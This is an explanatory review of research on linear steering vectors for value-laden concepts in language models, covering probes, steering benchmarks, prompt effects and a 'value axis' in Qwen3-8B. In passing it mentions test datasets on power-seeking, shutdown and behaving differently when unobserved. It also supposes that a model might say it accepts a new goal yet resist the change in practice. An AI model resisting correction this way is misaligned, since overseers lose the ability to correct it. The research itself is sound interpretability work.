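# How far linear steering of value-laden concepts generalises across contexts and models

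## What linear steering is and what counts as generalising

Linear steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Researchers have built vectors that shift a model's sentiment, its readiness to refuse a request and its confidence in its own work. Some of these vectors concern evaluation: whether a task is going well, how much the model prefers one option to another, whether a request is harmful, or a human value such as security. If such a vector kept its meaning and effect across all contexts and models, it would give developers a fairly direct way to influence a model's goals. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on which contexts and models the tests cover.

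### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number ("cat" might be 1777). An embedding table turns that number into a vector, often with more than a thousand entries, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network. The model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

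The list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. Layers do not overwrite it. Each one computes something from the activation and adds the result back in, which *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) writes, in essence, as

x_next = x + f(x)

where f stands for the layer's own computation. The running sum is the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It explains why steering is possible at all. Every later layer reads from the same sum, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 reaches layer 21 and all the rest, mixed in with whatever the model put there itself.

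### Finding a direction

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, so that each one is a point on a sheet of paper. Two texts that show some concept give the activations (2,1) and (4,1). Two texts that lack it give (1,1) and (1,3). The averages are (3,1) and (1,2), and subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives v = (2,−1). This recipe is the difference of means. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) applies it to 50 positive and 50 negative samples; in general, with N positive and M negative texts,

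v = (1/N) Σ h(positive text) − (1/M) Σ h(negative text)

where h is the activation at a chosen layer.

A linear probe is another way to find a direction. It computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, with the weights w and offset b fitted so that the sum predicts a label (concept present or absent) or a score. The weight vector w then serves as the direction. On the toy data, the probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups is w = (1,0), because the first number is above 1.5 for both positive points and below it for both negative ones. This probe ignores the second number, which the difference of means uses, so the two directions lie about 27 degrees apart. Both sort the four examples perfectly, and we can't tell from these points which direction matters to the rest of the network.

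Published methods vary more than this. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, Activation Addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, and Contrastive Activation Addition averages these differences over many pairs. Other methods work inside individual attention heads, or use the main axis of variation among the differences. One can also skip the averaging and use gradient descent to search for the vector that best produces the desired output. Hewitt (2026) argues in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that vectors found this way steer better than differences of means.

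### Adding a direction and removing it

Write v̂ for v scaled to length one. Addition is

h′ = h + αv̂

and α, the steering strength, sets how far to push. In the example v has length √5, about 2.24, so adding the whole of v means α = 2.24. Applied to the activation (1,2), this gives (3,1). The projection h·v̂, which measures how far an activation lies along the direction, rises from 0 to 2.24. A negative α pushes the other way.

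Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Ablation removes the 2.24 units of (3,1) that lie along v̂, leaving (1,2). Adding a direction tests whether more of it changes behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the behaviour depended on it. The usual practice, described in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), is to ablate the direction at every token and in every layer, presumably because a later layer could otherwise add it back.

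These formulas don't specify which tokens to steer or how to scale α, so two papers that both report steering with a vector can describe rather different interventions. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, steer all tokens in the prompt and the answer, and give α as a percentage of the average activation norm (length) at that layer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, add their vector only to the tokens that describe one of two tasks on offer. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, add theirs only at the last token.

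### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025. Many of the papers they classify use the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

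The intuition behind linear steering is older than today's language models. In early word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". According to Lee and colleagues, though, one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on a test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. The arithmetic worked for some relations and some test sets, and roughly the same is true of steering vectors now.

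The hypothesis combines several claims. One is that a linear function can read the concept from the activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear accessibility and treat it separately from the claim that the model stores features linearly. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), wanted "linear" to mean two other things. The first is that an activation further along v̂ expresses the concept more strongly or with more confidence. The second is that adding vectors combines their concepts, so if one vector stands for formality and another for French, their sum should give formal French. Olah was unsure whether readability belonged in the definition at all.

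One of these claims can be true when another is false. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier may separate two classes with a flat boundary even when no single direction moves every example from one class to the other. Hewitt has built vectors for language models that violate both scaling and addition.

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many concepts they cover. Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak form, in which models represent some or many features linearly, from a strong form, in which they represent all or nearly all features linearly. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form was good and the strong form was much more speculative. Later work has counted against the strong form. For example, models represent the days of the week in a circle, and Braun calls the strong claim almost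 certainly false for transformers.

The weak form survives, but Lee and colleagues argue that hardly anything could refute it, since a defender can always answer that a failed concept was not one of the "some". They propose that every claim specify four things: the model, the location inside it, the feature and the set of inputs. Under this proposal, a feature has a linear representation if some linear map predicts it from the activations with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output in the corresponding way. Whether a steering vector generalises then becomes a question of which of the four can change without making the claim false.

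Theory explains less about steering than its frequent citation suggests. The best-known proofs that training favours linear structure apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues note, but experiments tend to find that steering works best in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this difference.

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, infer that when a model has more concepts than dimensions, some concepts must overlap, so steering along one also moves others. They argue that this overlap explains why one vector can succeed and another fail on the same input, even when both are at nearly the same angle to the target.

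### Why evaluative concepts are a special case

Gilg and colleagues illustrate the distinction with ice cream. A model can represent ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation. If a prompt turns the model into a character who hates sweets, the model should still represent ice cream as equally cold, but as less good.

A direction for a descriptive concept generalises if it gives the same object the same score in every context. An evaluative direction that did this would be suspect, because its score for a given task should change when the model's standards change. Those standards can change with the persona (the character the model is playing), an instruction or further training. Researchers therefore cannot tell from activations alone whether an evaluative direction has generalised. They also need an independent measure of what the model currently prefers,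 usually its choices.

Whether a linear probe finds a concept can depend on how the data are labelled. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against linear coding. Probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%, because the model represented the board relative to the player to move. By analogy, a probe trained on "harmful" and "harmless" could miss a direction that a probe for "good by the current persona's standards" would find.

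Apparent failures to generalise are ambiguous in the same way. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that content a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be on the non-factual side of the same direction by the end. This is a failure if the direction is meant to detect lies. But if the direction tracks what fits the role the model has taken on, it may be tracking the same thing throughout.

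A state that moves with the model's standards probably still needs to do more to count as an evaluation. The philosopher Patrick Butlin observes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that a state which tracks a thing's goodness tracks some descriptive property, and may only describe the thing. To count as evaluating it, the state should also motivate a fitting action, such as continuing, approaching or avoiding. The philosopher Julia Haas argues that minds compute over both matters of fact and how good or bad those facts are. Gilg and colleagues turn such ideas into tests they can run on a model.

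The word used to name a direction is a poor guide to whether the direction is evaluative or only descriptive. "Harmful" sounds evaluative, but a harm direction may only classify requests, and a model with a villain persona can recognise a request as harmful and like it for that reason. Similarly, a security direction might mark text about security without affecting how much weight security has in the model's decisions. Even when a vector is evaluative, adding it to the representation of a task raises that task's rating without necessarily changing the standards behind the rating.

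### Kinds of generalisation

Researchers have tried steering vectors under changes of roughly six kinds:

- New prompts: the same concept in other words, in another answer format or at a later point in a conversation.
- New topics: a direction fitted on mathematics and coding, say, and applied to fiction.
- New tasks: Jiang and colleagues, for instance, take a direction from a guessing game and apply it to competition mathematics and to code.
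- New personas: a direction fitted on the default helpful assistant and applied while a prompt has the model play someone else.
- New checkpoints of one model: versions from before and after further training, such as the post-training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant.
- Other models: larger or smaller members of the same family, or models from another developer.

Generalising to another model usually means that the same procedure finds a working direction there too. This is a useful but weaker result than reusing the original vector, which requires learning a mapping between the two models' activation spaces. Activations in the two models may differ in length, and even where the lengths match, there is no reason for the fifth number in one to correspond to the fifth in the other. Checkpoints are an easier case. A fine-tuned model starts from the original weights, so the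 old vector can still be applied and researchers can measure directly how much of its effect remains.

Braun calls a direction universal if it points the same way in every context and language, even if its length varies between contexts. A steering vector that is universal in this sense can still need a different α in each new setting, and that α has to be found each time.

### Why reading can generalise where steering does not

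A direction can separate a concept reliably in new prompts and still fail to steer behaviour as expected, as Walsh and Barkett found in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled, and Walsh and Barkett looked for a similar pattern in the model. From 756 pairs of prompts, they built a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 that separates settled outcomes from open ones. It also separated prompts that were not used to build it, including a set written by a different model. They then steered with the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled" and by 12 when they steered towards "open", although opposite steering should have had opposite effects if the direction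 controlled risk-taking. The main runs used one layer and one token position in one small model, so steering at a different place might have done more.

Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along the direction drew wagers 84 francs larger. When the researchers controlled for features of the prompts such as domain and amount, the difference shrank to 5 francs, which is indistinguishable from zero.

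In the toy example, suppose the later layers make their choice from the second number alone. The probe w = (1,0) still reads the concept perfectly, and will keep doing so on new prompts as long as the first number carries the label. But adding any multiple of (1,0) changes only the first number, so it doesn't affect the choice. Lee and colleagues distinguish probing, which tests how a representation forms from the text, from steering, which tests whether the rest of the computation uses it.

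A direction that separates cases well can still steer poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true/false probe into smaller features and finds that the ones best aligned with the probe are often not the ones driving behaviour. Selecting features by both alignment and how active they were flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicts between instructions, the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 when used for steering, compared with 0.530 for an average of four separate probes.

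The layer at which a vector is added also matters. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes are most accurate at layer 27 but steering is most effective at layer 20. Gilg and colleagues see a similar gap in Gemma-3-27B, where their probe generalises best at layer 32 and steers best at layer 23. A plausible reason is that a late layer holds something close to the model's final judgement, with little computation left for an added vector to influence. A researcher who picks the layer by probe accuracy could therefore miss a real steering effect.

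Steering can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept, because a large enough push in any direction may damage the model. One setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides* had a raw score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. The random-direction control checks for this with a comparison run that adds a random vector of the same length at the same place. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,000, so the random vector pushes the model equally hard but contains almost none of the concept. Gilg and colleagues ran this check on their preference vector and found that the random direction had no effect on choices.

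Comparing steering vectors with random ones is a necessary control but a fairly lenient one, because a vector can easily outperform random ones even if much of its effect comes from the format of the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with five random vectors of matched length. The steering vectors beat the random ones by 4.94 standardised units when the answer options kept the coding used to make the vectors, but had no advantage when that coding was reversed.

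## Benchmarks of steering across prompts and behaviours

Answer format also mattered in an early broad test of steering vectors, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). Researchers had mostly tested vectors on the kind of prompt they came from and reported the average effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues built vectors for 40 behaviours, measured the effect on each input separately, and then changed the prompts. Their two main models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat, are small and old by today's standards, but later studies have kept the paper's measurements and most of its datasets.

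### Measuring steerability

Most of the questions come from Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model wrote 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 traits and attitudes. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the trait. In an item about power, a healthcare team offers the model influence over life-and-death decisions, and the model can either welcome the role or ask for a smaller, advisory one. To build a vector, Tan and colleagues appended each answer letter in turn, recorded the activation at that letter, and took the difference between the mean activations for answers that show the trait and answers that don't. They then added λ times this vector at the last token of new questions, with λ ranging from −1.5 to 1.5. λ multiplies the whole vector, so α = λ‖v‖ in the notation used above.

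Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The benchmark uses the gap between two of them:

m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

If the model can only give these two answers, the one with the trait has probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 50% at m = 0 and 73% at m = 1. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits the average m at each λ. A slope of 2 means adding the vector once raises m by about 2, which may not change the answer. For example, if m goes from −4 to −2, the probability of the trait answer rises from 2% to 12%, and the model still usually picks the other one.

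### Inputs that move the wrong way

The same slope can be computed for each input, and these slopes were much less consistent than the averages. For some behaviours they clustered around one positive value, while for others they formed two clusters. Sometimes one cluster was negative, meaning that steering towards the trait made the trait answer less likely for those inputs. In several datasets, steering had this reverse effect on almost half of the inputs.

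An average can hide such reversals. If steering raises m by 2 on two thirds of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the mean effect is +1, which looks like a moderate success. The share of reversed inputs can also mislead, because it counts a tiny drop in m the same as a large one. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would presumably raise m on about half of the inputs and lower it on the other half, so a share near 50% suggests that the vector has little control over the behaviour, not that it reliably produces the opposite behaviour.

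Part of the spread came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the trait so that the vector would not just encode "B". Even so, their vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the trait answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. In yes/no questions, vectors tended to work better when "Yes" was the trait answer. Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias.

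Steerability bias changes how far steering moves m, whereas the familiar tendency of models to favour one letter shifts m even without steering. Correcting the model's scores for that tendency therefore doesn't remove steerability bias, and balancing the training data didn't remove it either. Letters and yes/no wording explained much of the variance between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in many others.

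Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain this, since a new search on the worst datasets nearly always found the same best layer. The questions may have been poor, the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or one label, such as "short-sighted", may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately.

### Changing the system or user prompt

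To test new contexts, Tan and colleagues added a sentence to the system message (the instruction that precedes a conversation) or before the user's question. For a dataset on whether the model believes it is unobserved, the sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its opposite. In two tests, they built a vector under the ordinary prompt and applied it where the sentence before the user's question encouraged or discouraged the trait. In two harder tests, they built the vector under a system message that encouraged or discouraged the trait and applied it where the sentence before the question did the opposite.

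Vectors that worked under the original prompt mostly kept working when the prompt changed, but average steerability fell, especially in Qwen. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A rank correlation compares only orderings, so it would stay high even if every vector lost half its effect.

The researchers also divided the effect of each transferred vector by the effect of a vector built in the new setting. This ratio tended to be lower when the two prompts made the unsteered model behave more differently, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. These correlations are weak, but they suggest a problem for developers, who mainly want steering where the model doesn't already behave as they wish. Larger differences in unsteered behaviour were more strongly correlated with lower cosine similarity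 between the vectors built from the two prompts (−0.63 and −0.86).

These tests are also relevant to the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so success on prompts similar to the training prompts supports only local linearity. Testing whether one direction works everywhere requires a change of setting.

Steerability depended more on the dataset a vector came from than on the model it steered. Steerability in Llama and Qwen correlated at 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. This could mean that different models represent these behaviours in similar ways, or just that some question sets are better made than others.

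### Seven prompts for the same behaviour

If the data matter so much, better training prompts might improve the weak vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 of the datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat. Each training prompt added one or more of three elements to the question: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gave seven prompt types. They excluded the bare question because its positive and negative versions would be identical. For each prompt type and dataset, they built a vector from 250 samples and tested it on 500 others, always with the same test format and λ = 1.

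Steering raised m on average with every prompt type, and no type was clearly the best. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way (29–43% across prompt types and 3–50% across datasets). On the six most steerable datasets, m rose by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the prompt type, and 9.5–22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable, about half did, and some prompt types lowered m on average.

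Although the seven vectors performed similarly, they pointed in different directions. Cosine similarities between prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, or angles of 86 to 31 degrees. Sampling noise can't explain this, because two vectors of the same type have a cosine above 0.99 with 200 or more samples. Some of the difference comes from where the activation was measured, which was just after the answer when the prompt had a letter filled in and just before it otherwise. But the cosine could be as low as 0.25 even between two prompt types that both had the letter filled in.

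Two vectors at nearly right angles can have the same effect if the later layers respond only to a small component they share. For example, if those layers respond only to the first number in an activation, (1,5,0) and (1,0,5) have identical effects, although their cosine is 0.04. The rest of each vector would come from the prompt format. If this were the full explanation, the same inputs should respond to each vector, but Braun's thesis, which extends these experiments on the same model and datasets, finds that they don't. Across datasets, the effects of different prompt types often correlate above 0.8. Across single inputs, the correlations are mixed, and the effects of vectors built from worked examples alone correlate negatively with those of many other vectors.

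Braun concludes that each prompt type gives a different linear approximation of a behaviour that the model represents nonlinearly, and that better training data can't fix this. The first claim is plausible, and is one reason to steer along curves instead of straight lines. The second claim goes beyond what the experiment shows, because all seven prompt types reuse the same questions. If those questions mix several behaviours under one label, new questions might still help.

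### Two geometric predictors

Both studies by Braun looked for signs in the training activations that a steering vector will work. One sign is directional agreement, which is the mean cosine similarity between the steering vector s and the activation differences Δᵢ that it averages, one for each training pair.

Take two differences, (3,1) and (3,−1). Their average is (3,0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. The differences (1,3) and (1,−3) are just as long, but their average is only (1,0), and the cosines drop to 0.32. Most of each difference has cancelled out. Braun also measures this cancellation through lengths, with the ratio

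M = (average length of the Δᵢ) / (length of s)

which can never be below 1. It is about 1.05 in the first example and 3.16 in the second. For the most steerable datasets M is close to 2, and for the least steerable it exceeds 4. If the differences all have about the same length, M is one over the mean cosine, so these values correspond to cosines of roughly 0.5 and 0.25. Even the best datasets are thus some way from having a single shared direction.

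The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. After projecting both groups onto that line, Braun and colleagues compute

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. Suppose the means are at +1 and −1. With standard deviations of 0.5, d′ is 4, and for bell-shaped groups a cut at the midpoint misplaces about 2% of points. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the cut misplaces about 31%.

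Across the 36 datasets, both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with average effect, share of reversed inputs and overall steerability rank. In the six most steerable datasets, the differences point roughly the same way, while in the six least steerable, many are close to perpendicular to the vector. The lengths of the differences vary about as much, relative to their mean, in more steerable datasets as in less steerable ones, so disagreement in direction seems to be the main problem. This provides an easy check before steering, although the evidence comes from one old model and one way of building vectors.

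Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more. With an instruction and no filled-in letter, ten samples were enough in most datasets to give a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the final one. But these vectors steered no better than the rest, probably because the same instruction precedes every question and shifts every activation in a similar way, whether or not that shift has much to do with the behaviour. Directional agreement can therefore help predict which behaviours will be steerable under one prompt format, but it is a poor guide to which format to use.

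Braun also fitted linear classifiers to the activations, and these separated the positive and negative examples almost completely, even in datasets where steering works badly. This is not evidence of another case of readout without control, because the classifiers had 1,000 training points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a flat boundary can nearly always separate that many points, however one labels them. The separation would be informative only on new examples.

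Both predictors use only activations at the layer where the vector is built. A preliminary Anthropic post from May 2026 reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### From answer letters to written text

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the score depends on two logits at one position. Tan and colleagues give two reasons to trust it: A and B were consistently the two highest-scoring tokens, and earlier work had found that models usually go on to write text that matches the letter they chose. But the score doesn't measure anything written after the letter, so a vector could score well and still ruin the text that follows.

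In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity from 100 pairs of contrasting texts per property, and varied the steering strength λ between −5 and 5. They used automatic classifiers and similar measures to score how much each property changed, and separately measured repetition, fluency and similarity to reference summaries.

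Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability in all the models, but the text deteriorated above a strength of about 2. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news that was not in the article, and did so more when steered for sentiment than for readability. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Text from larger models deteriorated less under strong steering.

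Toxicity behaved differently. In Llama 3 8B, summary quality dropped noticeably once λ exceeded 1, but the summaries only became toxic at about 2. At that strength, some of the toxic output was repeated abusive keywords, which a classifier may well score as successful steering.

The same study compared steering with simply asking. These are average scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles:

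| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, λ = 1 | Steering, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering had about the same effect as prompting at λ = 1 and a much larger one at λ = 2, where text quality starts to decline. In larger models the two methods were about equally strong, and prompting barely reduced quality. Combining them worked best. Gemma 3 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction with λ = 0.5 plus a matching prompt, while steering alone needed λ of about 1.5. The combination also made Llama 3 3B write toxic summaries at moderate strengths, which neither method did alone.

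So a vector's effect depends on what the prompt already asks for. This is useful for a developer who controls both the vector and the prompt. A vector is less dependable for holding a value in place whatever users write, since a strength that is safe under one prompt may be too weak or too strong under another.

All the steering vectors described so far needed contrasting examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether a model's own neurons could be used for steering instead. When a neuron in a feed-forward network fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly it fired, so it is in effect a built-in steering vector that the context switches on and off. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons, based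 on the passages that activate them and what they contribute to the output.

In the open-weight models tested, these neuron vectors steered about as well as trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They therefore compared better with trained methods at steering than at detection, the opposite of the pattern in the wager experiment described earlier. A neuron's vector has no training set of lettered answers, so it can't pick up a bias from the letters that way, although a multiple-choice test could still introduce one.

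### Values compared with styles

Model-Written Evaluations has hardly any stylistic datasets, so it can't show whether values are harder to steer than styles. The 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues used cover politics, religion, moral philosophy and personality, along with attitudes to power, wealth, shutdown and changes of goal. Steerability varies a great deal among the value-laden behaviours. One of the most steerable datasets concerns corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or change an AI system, and tests whether the model would accept a new goal that is no more or less dangerous than its present one. A dataset on preferring a small reward now to a larger one later has low steerability overall, and its inputs split into two clusters. The good result for corrigibility is therefore no reason to expect the same for power-seeking or wealth-seeking.

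In the summaries, readability, which is a matter of style, and sentiment, which is an evaluative tone, were both easy to steer. Toxicity resisted steering, which Braun and colleagues attributed to safety training. This suggests that a behaviour is hard to steer when training has worked against it, and that whether it counts as a value or a style matters less, though one resistant property is weak evidence. Later benchmarks cover more value-laden behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a framework that tests five steering methods on 17 datasets about safety, including bias, social behaviour and normative judgment.

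The corrigibility result is also weaker evidence about the model's goals than its name suggests. The vector changes how the model answers when asked whether it would accept a new goal, but a model that answers "yes" more readily might still resist the change while carrying out a task.

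## Directions extracted from success and failure at a task

Most of the vectors in these benchmarks come from questions about attitudes, which a model can answer without carrying out a task. In two studies from 2026, researchers instead compared activations from success and failure at one task, then tested whether the resulting direction meant the same thing in unrelated tasks. Psychologists who study emotion call this property goal-conduciveness, which is how far events help or hinder the current goal. It is evaluative in the sense used above, since the same event can score differently when the goal changes.

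### A guessing game with a hidden criterion

Jiang and colleagues built their direction, the value axis, for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. The name comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system through rewards. In RL, the value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A chess position, for example, has a high value if it will probably lead to a win. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model computes something similar partway through an answer.

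The data came from a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The user replies +1 or −1 to each attempt, and moves on to another paragraph after a success or five failures. The criterion stays the same throughout. The player works it out somewhere between the second and sixth paragraph, and from then on succeeds on the first try.

Qwen's own games were too noisy, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 games in Qwen's style, with the discovery at a chosen point, and recorded Qwen's activations on the transcripts. They drew the criteria from a pool of 50, of which 15 concerned form, such as using a semicolon, and 35 concerned content, such as naming a gemstone or a chess term.

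The vector uses one paragraph from each game, the first one after the discovery. Some token in that paragraph satisfies the criterion (the dash, say). The researchers subtract the average activation before that token from the average after it:

v = (1/C) Σ [mean h(tokens after) − mean h(tokens before)]

where the sum runs over the C conversations. To score a new text, they take the cosine between v and the activation at each token and average over the text. They mostly used layer 21. Directions from before layer 13 are nearly at right angles to those from later layers, so whatever the axis captures seems to form in the middle of the network.

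The first test was whether the value axis could tell "before" from "after" in games with 25 new criteria. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "after" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "before" example, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because every "after" token comes later in its paragraph than every "before" token, in both the old and new games. A direction that represented only position in the paragraph could therefore score well. Testing on new criteria shows that the axis isn't tied to dashes or gemstones, but it can't distinguish success from position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may contain components specific to how they built it.

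They also checked which tokens the direction makes more likely, by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. They highlight words of encouragement, such as the Chinese for "figure out a way" and "bonus points", but the full list of 30 is more mixed. Its first two entries mean "other problems" and "omission", and the fourth means "mining, etc." The tests outside the game are much more informative.

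### Transfer to mathematics and code

One of these tests used 455 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. After Qwen attempted each question, Jiang and colleagues asked "Do you think your answer is correct?" and filled in the reply themselves. The activation lay further along the value axis for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, it lay further along for "no", so the axis isn't simply a direction for agreement.

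The signal was also present before the reply. The researchers sampled 100 replies per question and counted the model as confident if more than half were "yes". The average score over the ten tokens before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. This test concerns the model's stated confidence in its answer, which may not match whether the answer is correct.

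Scores on the axis also tracked backtracking. The model made ten attempts at each question, and about a third of the 4,550 attempts contained a backtracking phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These attempts scored lower on the axis on average than the rest, and the score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. The comparison matched attempts by position in 500-token bands, so position in the text can't explain the difference.

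For code, the researchers compared correct Python solutions to 225 problems from the practice site LeetCode with four kinds of damaged version. These had logical bugs written by GPT-4, syntax errors such as a missing colon, shuffled lines, or single-letter variable names. The correct version tended to score higher in all four comparisons. The gap was 1.05 standard deviations for shuffled lines and 0.69 for single-letter names, and smaller for bugs and syntax errors.

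That order doesn't fit well with the idea that the axis estimates the chance of success. Renaming variables to single letters doesn't affect how well a program runs, while a bug or a missing colon may stop it from running. Jiang and colleagues suggest that damage is harder to detect when the code keeps its structure. This could explain the small gaps for bugs, but not why harmless renaming made such a difference. The axis may partly track how normal the code looks, which is often a fair guide to whether it works.

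Steering changed the same behaviours. The researchers gave the model 400 unfinished AIME attempts and asked whether each would reach the right answer. Steering towards high value made "yes" more common, and steering towards low value made it less common. When they inverted the question, steering towards high value made "yes" less common. When they steered the model throughout an attempt, steering towards high value suppressed backtracking and steering towards low value induced it. On LeetCode, steering towards high value produced shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds), while steering towards low value produced long programs with rambling comments. The effects also had the expected signs at several nearby layers.

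Something in the vector affects how sure the model acts. Shorter programs alone would be weak evidence of this, because a vector that meant "near the end" might also shorten them. But steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, and inverting the question reversed the effect on "yes". Position in the text or general damage to the model would have trouble explaining all of these results. These measures don't show that the model solves problems better or worse.

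### Training a preference for a word

Jiang and colleagues then trained new preferences into the model to test whether the value axis would track them. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely relative to the other. They trained each of 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a short list, such as "bolt cutter" from a list that also included "dolphin", "broccoli" and "accordion". After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

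The researchers next wrote each option into the model's answer and checked which one scored highest on the value axis. The preferred word came first in 36.2% of trials, up from a near-chance 21%. The score rose in 44 of the 50 copies. Ten other copies were trained to avoid a word, and that word came last in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

These shifts are real but much smaller than the change in behaviour. Copies that choose a word almost nine times in ten still give some other word a higher value in nearly two thirds of trials. DPO probably produced the choices mostly through other changes.

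The effect spread beyond the lists. When the preferred word appeared in ordinary sentences, its value rose about 25 times as much as that of control words. The researchers also asked 20 of the copies to use their preferred word when naming functions and variables. The resulting programs were shorter, with fewer comments and type hints, much as if the copies had been steered towards high value. Control words had no such effect, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

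### On the right track versus desirable

Jiang and colleagues report in a footnote that adding the value axis to an option while the model was reading the list in the user's message did not make the model pick that option more often. The option's selection rate was highest, at about 38%, with almost no steering, and fell as steering increased in either direction. This counts against the natural interpretation that the value axis measures how much the model likes something.

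After DPO, too, the value axis responded to a preferred word only once the model had used it in its answer. In ten of the trained copies, the share of trials in which the preferred word ranked first on the axis rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's list.

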